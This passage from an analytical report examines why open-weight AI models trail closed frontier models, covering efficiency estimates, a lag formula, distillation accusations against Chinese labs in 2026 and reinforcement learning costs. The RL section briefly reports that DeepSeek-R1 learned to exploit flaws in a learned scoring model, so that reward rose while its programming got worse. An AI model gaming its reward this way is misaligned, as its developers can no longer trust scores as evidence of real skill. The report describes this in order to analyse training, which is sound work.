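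Scher's method probably exaggerates the gain. It uses the model with the least training compute at each capability level, so one estimate that is far too low can set the trend. The estimated gains at individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and the training figures leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. However, one commenter who called the method unreliable predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

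Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, cites a range of threefold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen ninefold to 900-fold a year, but this is a poor measure of algorithmic progress because it also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and savings in running the models.

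### Gains that favour large training runs

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so the richest labs benefit more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

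Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than those with small budgets. The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gave them a 3,360-fold gain, most of it from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

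This weakens the convergence argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by three of the same researchers. The paper assumes that a developer with a fixed budget gets the same yearly efficiency gain as the frontier lab. If the largest gains require large training runs, that developer falls further behind than the paper's model predicts.

The leading open developers are in a better position because they already train models at large scale. The evidence is also limited. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and Ho describes the researchers as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude.

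If they are right, though, part of the measured efficiency progress comes from growth in compute. By their calculation, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because labs train larger models, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Open and closed labs all use Transformers now, so the growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't help an open developer catch up.

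Methods like these are also hard for a poorer lab to discover, because they may look unremarkable in a small test. It can instead wait for a richer lab to show that a method works on a large scale, provided that lab reveals what it did.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Moving from the oldest dataset to the newest cut the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the same change in recipe.

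Any open developer could use these recipes and datasets, so the experiment shows how much efficiency a lab can gain from public work alone. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think the true figure is higher, partly because their models were too small to benefit from some improvements. But they also suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less than small ones.

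### The lag that these rates imply

The lag formula converts these rates into months. An open developer catches up to an older closed model because its own compute grows and the compute needed to match that model shrinks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If the open developer's compute grows as fast and efficiency improves sixfold a year, its effective compute grows 30-fold a year. With a tenth of the closed lab's compute, it is log(10)/log(30) = 0.68 years behind, or about eight months.

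The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The results are simple arithmetic on published estimates, and none of the researchers cited here made these forecasts. The last column uses the 35-fold difference in research compute between OpenAI in 2024 and MiniMax in 2025.

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with 1/35 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Compute growth only | 17 months | 27 months |
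| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 6 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 5 months | 7 months |

Fivefold annual growth in training compute may be too high an estimate for recent models, since OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency still improved sixfold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be 11 months behind instead of eight.

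Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag even when closed labs benefit equally, because the frontier passes through each level of capability more quickly. But if closed labs' compute advantage doubled every year, the lag would still grow by about 2.4 months a year with sixfold efficiency gains, and by about 1.5 months a year with 60-fold gains.

The observed lag on private benchmarks, eight to ten months, matches what the formula gives for a tenfold difference in compute and efficiency gains of threefold to sixfold a year. Open models lag less on public tests. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the four-month lag that Epoch AI found would mean that the best open developer has about a third of the closed lab's effective compute instead of a tenth. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release would mean that Moonshot had more than half.

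Several things could explain the difference. Training on a stronger model's outputs could help an open developer get more out of its compute, and a threefold gain would by itself cut the lag from eight months to four. Tuning towards public benchmarks makes open models' public scores look better, and every month that a closed lab holds back a finished model takes a month off the measured lag. Closed labs also waste some compute, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4. The lag is measured using whichever open developer is doing best at the time, so the luck and skill of a whole group of labs help to shorten it.

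Comparing scores instead of months suggests that open developers are offsetting less of their compute disadvantage than the four-month figure implies. If two labs have equally good methods, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, in the capability equation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and 24 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about nine ECI points. The same conversion using the three generations of Llama gives about six to 11 points. Epoch AI's average score gap for early 2026 was eight points, close to what a tenfold difference in compute would produce if open developers had no efficiency advantage.

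The four-month figure looks better mainly because of Epoch AI's generous rule for ties. The comparison between scores and compute is rough, since *k* comes from older Llama models and may differ for reasoning models. If the real difference in compute is closer to 35-fold, the expected gap is about 14 points, so open developers must be making up for a good part of their disadvantage.

### How methods reach open developers

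These calculations assume that open developers learn each new method immediately. Methods reach them through published papers, job changes and conversations between researchers. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that frontier labs had stopped publishing their advances, so those advances were spreading mainly through staff who changed jobs. Open developers can also build on each other's models. DeepSeek, for example, used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models as the base for smaller versions of R1, so it didn't have to pre-train those itself.

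Developers can sometimes build a rival program from a rough outline of the original. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, the rival to DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2, knew the original's broad design but not its exact architecture, loss functions (the formulas that score errors during training) or training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. RoseTTAFold halved the compute in seven months, which corresponds to a gain of about threefold a year. But it was less accurate, and in his Epoch AI essay Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall.

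Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months after its release, with perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute. Epoch AI says rapid efficiency gains make this "less of a mystery", especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. But even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen only by a factor of 2.3 in that time. A 60-fold yearly gain would have cut it by a factor of 4.3, still short of the estimated tenfold difference. OpenAI may have finished o1 well before announcing it, which would have given methods longer to improve, and the estimate of o1's compute is very rough.

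These cases show that competitors can reproduce a secret method within months, but they don't show that copying helps open developers more than closed ones. Ho points out that closed developers also copy open ones. Some researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral, a French company that releases open models, but others move from universities and smaller labs to the richest companies. Leading labs in the San Francisco Bay Area may also learn more from each other than distant competitors can learn from them. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, the fastest known reproduction was by another well-funded closed lab.

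Ho also cites economic research on how companies benefit from each other's work. In one study, when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3%. He admits that the result isn't directly comparable to training efficiency, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

Slow copying of better algorithms would lengthen the lag. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and an open developer gets each method six months after a closed lab. The open developer's methods would then be about 2.4 times less efficient, which would add roughly three months to the eight-month lag. Faster copying could remove those three months, but not the eight that come from having less compute. To catch up further, an open developer needs better methods than the closed lab has, or help that benefits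 followers more than leaders, such as the outputs of a stronger model.

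## How much training on rivals' outputs helps open developers

To distil a rival's model, a lab gives that model (the teacher) a large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers. The word distillation first meant something narrower. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2015, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The two versions penalise the student differently for each token:

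- Original method: −Σ *p*(*x*) × log *q*(*x*), added up over every token *x* that the teacher could have chosen
- Training on answers: −log *q*(*x*), for the one token *x* that the teacher chose

Here *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 30%. The original method teaches the student both numbers. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the full probabilities, so a rival sees only the word the teacher picked and would need many answers to the same question to estimate the percentages. For this reason, Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, describes today's practice as a use of synthetic data.

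The most valuable outputs are transcripts of a model's reasoning, according to Anthropic in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A lab can also ask the stronger model to clean up existing data, write practice tasks or grade another model's work. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

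Distillation suits a lab that has money but can't buy enough chips, because it can pay for output generated on another company's chips. Closed labs also distil from their own unreleased models.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek made its smaller versions of R1 by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's own:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
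|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder one. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.)

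The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but scored only about nine points above guessing on GPQA. Ho finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. One likely reason for the difference is that worked solutions can teach a method fairly quickly, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge that a small model may not have.

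Ho therefore looked for savings across a broader range of tasks. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so he treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. Another hint comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts.

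One of these examples is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Ho bases his guess of a several-fold gain on them. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

The lag formula converts Ho's guess into months. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, an open developer that lost a twofold gain from distillation would fall about two and a half months further behind. Losing a threefold gain would add about four months to its lag, and losing a fivefold gain would add nearly six. These are large increases compared with a lag of four months on public benchmarks. Ho suspects that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks than in general, so the effect on private benchmarks could be smaller.

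### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of violating the company's terms of service by collecting Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. The table's last column uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Capabilities targeted | Implied tokens |
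|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 billion |

Lambert thinks the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he calls DeepSeek's share negligible. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share may matter more than he suggests, since Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. But the models trained on R1's outputs were small and had little training in reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's own models could already reason well, so a similar amount of data may have helped them less.

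Anthropic claims that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It reports how much the labs collected but not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with all three labs and uses the accusations to argue for export controls.

The dispute became political after Moonshot previewed Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model*.

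Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim about Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The timing also casts doubt on the White House's claim. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) dates Fable's release to 1 July, only 15 days before Kimi K3's preview. Cloutier and colleagues put the release in early June, but even five weeks is a short time to collect data, train on it and prepare such a large model. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May.

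There is better evidence that Moonshot used outputs from some version of Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model can learn to do this from training text written by Claude. But these answers don't show which Claude model wrote the text, whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, or how much it improved Kimi K3.

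*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded to the White House by 23 July. The Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, attributing the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. An American official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

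In October, Anthropic also accused Z.ai of extracting cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the accusation is true, GLM-5.3 remained well behind despite the distillation. Barry measured its lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

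### Whether restrictions would lengthen the lag

If distillation explains why the lag is short, closed labs and governments should be able to lengthen it by hiding models' reasoning, restricting access and taking legal action. In May, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that such changes "will not be a determining factor" in the balance between open and closed models.

One of his reasons is that distillation can't replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. Another is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap* that the best public dataset of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried and failed to improve on it with stronger teachers, and nobody has worked out why. If Claude's newest model is no better as a teacher than an older one, losing access to it should do open developers little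 harm.

MiniMax seems to have thought otherwise. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax may have been wrong about the benefit, or it may be better than academic researchers at using a strong teacher. Lambert himself suspects that Chinese labs have made progress on this problem.

Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, any lab could catch up with Kimi K3 or GLM by training on their outputs, but few have. This is good evidence that distillation isn't enough by itself, though a lab that already has good researchers and infrastructure could still gain a lot from it.

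The technology writer Ben Thompson believes that distillation is becoming more useful because developers can use a rival's model to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert disagrees. He recalls that Thinking Machines made some 20 to 40 million attempts in a single final training run, and thinks having a model like Fable grade that many would be far too slow and expensive. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but all of DeepSeek's reported exchanges amount to less than 1% of the number of attempts in such a run.

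In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu expects restrictions on distillation to cause only a temporary setback. He thinks some Chinese labs distil because they lack good data, which they could eventually buy from a domestic data industry. Independent labs would suffer most, while Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance could draw on data from their other businesses. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are independent and make many of the best open-weight models, so even a temporary setback for them would lengthen the measured lag behind closed models.

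Open developers could also train on the outputs of each other's models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early fine-tuning data for Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This would help developers behind the open-weight leader much more than the leader, which has no stronger open model to learn from, and the lag behind closed models depends on the leader.

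The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lambert accepts that a few samples from a closed model can move a Chinese lab forward by a few months in a specific area, such as a type of agent task. Losing that gain might not decide who wins, but it would noticeably lengthen a four-month lag.

Legal action also faces obstacles. According to RedMonk's analysis, reported by @IT, distillation is not illegal in itself, and closed labs usually complain about breaches of their terms of service rather than copyright because the law on copyright in AI models is unsettled. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models. Closed labs also lose sales when they tighten access. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, and Lambert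 doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access through an API.

### Open models since closed labs tightened access

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users in September 2024, which was an early test of whether open developers could catch up without training on it. DeepSeek-R1 caught up within months, but OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining the hidden reasoning anyway, so the case doesn't show how well DeepSeek would have done without it.

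Closed labs have since done more to prevent distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorised copying in April 2026. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that methods introduced in recent months had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available 11 days after Anthropic's announcement. It was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. This counts against the idea that open developers fall behind as soon as they lose access to Claude. But we can infer little from it about the longer term, because Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on data it already had. Anthropic's measures also don't stop anyone from using other companies' models.

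Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. A 90% cut to Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax would leave 15 to 40 billion, about as much as Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning dataset. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, and the upper end of that range is about what it takes to distil R1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's cut applies to reasoning while Lambert counted whole exchanges, and because the labs may have been collecting much more by autumn than in February.

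A better test will come in 2027, from models trained mostly on data gathered after the restrictions. If open developers had been relying heavily on distillation, their lag should grow by several months. It should grow most in coding and agent tasks, which Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax targeted, and more for the independent labs than for Alibaba or Xiaomi.

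## Whether reinforcement learning favours well-funded closed labs

Distillation can give an open developer a head start, but Ho and Lambert think the developer must still do its own reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model using scores of its attempts at tasks. DeepSeek spent very little on RL for R1. Labs have since put far more compute into RL, so R1 may be a poor guide to whether open developers can keep up.

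### How a model learns from its own attempts

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, each training step went like this:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
2. It wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning at length before each one.
3. A simple program scored the answers. It compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against test cases.
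4. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for the same question, then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on an answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

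If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. A lab therefore has to keep finding tasks that its model solves only some of the time. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a right answer.

Three costs grow as models take on harder work:

- **Generating attempts.** R1-Zero's attempts cost about four cents each in computing. An agent that uses tools for hours costs much more. At a dollar per attempt, 40 million attempts, the upper end of Lambert's figure for Thinking Machines, would cost $40 million.
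- **Building environments.** An RL environment is a set of tasks with tools and an automatic scorer. A mathematics problem needs little more than the right answer, but a software task needs a working copy of the program and tests that the model can't cheat.
- **Running long tasks.** DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's attempts in about 650 rounds, which took 18 minutes each on average. If every round had taken a day, the run would have lasted almost two years. Labs can update the model while other attempts are still running, but more chips do little to speed up a single long attempt.

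### The cheap success of R1

DeepSeek's cost figures for R1 and those in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) together support the view that reinforcement learning helped open developers. Both sets of figures assume that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 per hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3 | 2,783,000 | $5.57 million |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
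| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three stages added only about 5% to the cost of the base model. The R1-Zero and R1 runs together took less than 12 days. Ho allows about three months for a lab to reproduce a rival's model from its full recipe, but a lab that already has a strong base model can copy a new RL method much faster. DeepSeek also published its algorithm, scoring rules and settings, so other open developers could start from them.

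The $294,000 total for these stages leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and Epoch AI considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated. Epoch AI roughly estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, but it assumes that OpenAI used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference therefore comes from the base models and doesn't show which company's RL was cheaper.

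There are good reasons to think R1's success was a one-off. Labs had only just begun to use RL at scale for reasoning, so a small amount of compute produced large gains. DeepSeek also trained R1 mainly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had little RL data for software engineering and gave this as the reason to expect improvement in the next version.

RL also adds relatively little to the cost of a model until it costs about as much as the base model, after which it accounts for most of the total. Suppose a base model costs 100 units and RL costs 5. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 105 to 150, which a poorer lab might be able to afford. Another tenfold increase raises it to 600.

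However, open developers have caught up quickly in cases other than R1. They matched the first closed models of the agent era in six months or less, which is within the four to nine months measured for reasoning models.

### What more RL compute buys

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. DeepSeek increased its spending too. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training its base model, and by December 2025 the company was spending more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training.

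xAI's larger budget didn't buy a lasting lead, since Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 four months later.

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance rises with RL compute. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

- *C* is the RL compute used so far, and *R* is the share of problems the model solves.
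- *R*₀ is the share it solves before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling that it approaches with unlimited compute.
- *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

If this curve describes RL in general, a tenfold advantage in compute matters a great deal at first and very little later. The table uses invented values, with both labs' models starting at 20%, a ceiling of 60% and *B* set to 1.

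| Poorer lab's RL compute | Poorer lab's score | Score with ten times the compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × *M* | 23.6% | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| *M* | 40.0% | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 10 × *M* | 56.4% | 59.6% | 3.2 points |
| 100 × *M* | 59.6% | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

Labs may be far from the ceiling, though. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that scores level off only well beyond the compute that most developers can afford. Before that point, a simpler law fits about as well, in which each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same number of points. A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute would then stay a constant number of points behind. The law's predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

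The ceiling depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the arithmetic in a model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A lab that didn't know about this change could not make up the difference with any amount of compute. But MiniMax, an open developer, had already discovered and published it. ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study, uses only existing methods, so open developers can use it too.

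Finding good methods is harder for a lab with little compute, because some methods that look better in small runs turn out worse in large ones. Khatri and colleagues' experiments took well over twice as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's post-training of R1, and used newer chips. Their curves relating performance to compute reduce the disadvantage for smaller labs, which can use them to estimate a method's maximum performance from a shorter run. The experiments covered only mathematics and code, so they don't show whether the curves hold for long agent tasks.

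A richer lab can also move to a new curve, since each curve applies to a fixed model and set of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ScaleRL, highlights Khatri and colleagues' finding that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, then surpassed it. This favours labs that can afford to pre-train large models, but Kimi K3 shows that these include some open developers.

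RL may also ease the chip shortage for Chinese labs. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference, and Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host on the podcast, says Chinese chips are especially useful for inference. He adds that Chinese labs serve fewer users, which leaves more of their chips free for research. But if RL costs keep growing tenfold per generation, a few million Chinese chips will not be enough to match closed labs' spending.

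### Who can afford the environments

Lambert thinks environments may separate the labs more than compute does. He told the podcast host Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to pull ahead in law, healthcare and finance. Experts who charge hundreds of dollars an hour have to write the tasks and the scoring for these fields, and he doubts that Chinese labs will pay them. He imagines a lab spending a billion dollars on data, and as much again on compute and on talent.

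That figure is a guess, and outsiders know the prices mostly from hearsay. A researcher at a Beijing lab told Shao that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundred million, for exclusive use of an obscure dataset. Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same dataset for a tenth or a twentieth of the price.

If this is common, environments favour closed labs less than their budgets suggest. A $100 million dataset would cost most of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025, but a follower would pay $5 million to $10 million. The follower's main disadvantage would be a wait of two or three months, which would account for much of the lag on public benchmarks. Lambert confirms part of this account, saying that suppliers sell some data to several customers, which makes it cheaper than data made to order.

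Chinese labs may have only recently begun to buy this way. When Lambert visited them in April 2026, he was surprised by how little outside data they seemed to use and heard complaints about its quality. By July, he and Brand were hearing about new Chinese data companies and labs that wanted to buy environments. Brand cautions that the labs may not have told them everything in April.

Open developers can also have models write the tasks, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. On a much smaller scale, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used about 1,000 synthetic tasks to train trip-planning agents, with only 16 Nvidia A100 chips for its largest model. A DeepSeek model converted each written plan into a structured form so that a program could check whether it met the traveller's requirements. Much of trip planning can be checked this way once someone writes down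 the constraints, even though it seems like a matter of taste.

Public task collections help too. Khatri and colleagues trained on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. But a collection loses its value as models learn to solve everything in it. Lambert thinks the main work of frontier data research is creating problems that today's best models still fail and can't solve by cheating. He is sure that Chinese labs are doing the same.

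Cheating is hardest to prevent when a model does the scoring. DeepSeek used a scoring model trained on preference data to make R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. With longer use, R1 learned to exploit the scorer's flaws. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

DeepSeek has since adopted a different approach, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that a program can't check, it prepares rubrics, or lists of what a good answer should contain. The model grades its own attempts against them, and DeepSeek uses RL to improve the grading as well. The company says this needs only a small amount of human labelling.

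If the approach works in fields such as law and medicine, open developers could avoid much of the cost that Lambert expects to hold them back. Experts would still have to write good rubrics, and a model may miss errors in its own work that a lawyer or doctor would catch. DeepSeek reports that the grading is robust, but outsiders would need to test the model on professional work to confirm this.

DeepSeek also changed how it combines skills. It first used RL to train more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then generated its own answers and learned from the specialists' probabilities for each next token. This is close to distillation in its original sense, and DeepSeek could use it because it owned all the specialist models. The method replaced a stage that trained the model on many kinds of task at once.

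### Whether the lag is longer where scoring is hard

If RL favours closed labs mainly because good scorers are expensive, open models should lag most on tasks that are hard to score. R1's results against the December 2024 version of o1 give an early comparison:

| Test | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
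| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 did as well as OpenAI's o1 on tasks for which DeepSeek had plenty of practice problems with checkable answers. It fell furthest behind o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, even though those answers are also easy to check. RL can improve how a model reasons, but a model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so cheap RL doesn't make up for a smaller or less well-trained base model.

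Mozilla's September 2026 figures fit the hypothesis better, because Kimi K3 came much closer to closed models on coding tasks that a program checks than on professional knowledge work.

Cyber tasks are a counterexample. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, and whether an exploit works is about as clear a result as RL could use. Yet open models lag further behind on cyber tasks than on the general index. One possible reason, unrelated to scoring, is that some developers leave cyber data out of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

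Task length may matter at least as much as how easy a task is to score. AISI found that open models had a longer lag behind closed ones on long simulated attacks than on short cyber tasks, although success is easy to judge in both. Training on long tasks costs more, and a model gets less information from each attempt when it receives only one score after hours of work. A better test would compare open and closed models on short and long private tasks, with easy-to-score and hard-to-score tasks of each length. If the lag depended mainly on length, the likelier cause would be differences in compute, rather than the differences in expert-written environments that a lag depending mainly on scoring would suggest.

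The next new training method will show more clearly whether R1 was a one-off. Researchers could measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model that uses it, on both private and public tests. If it takes four to nine months again, even though RL now costs far more, R1 was part of a pattern. If it takes more than a year, while well-funded closed labs copy the method within weeks, RL probably now favours labs with more money. Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to widen the gap, but said in July 2026 that it seemed to be "going the opposite direction".

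## Whether private data and user feedback give closed labs a lasting lead

A rival with enough money can buy chips and often the same RL environments that closed labs use. Records of how millions of people use a product are harder to get, because a company has to attract those users first. If such records make models much better, closed labs could stay ahead even of open developers that match their spending.

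### Four kinds of private data

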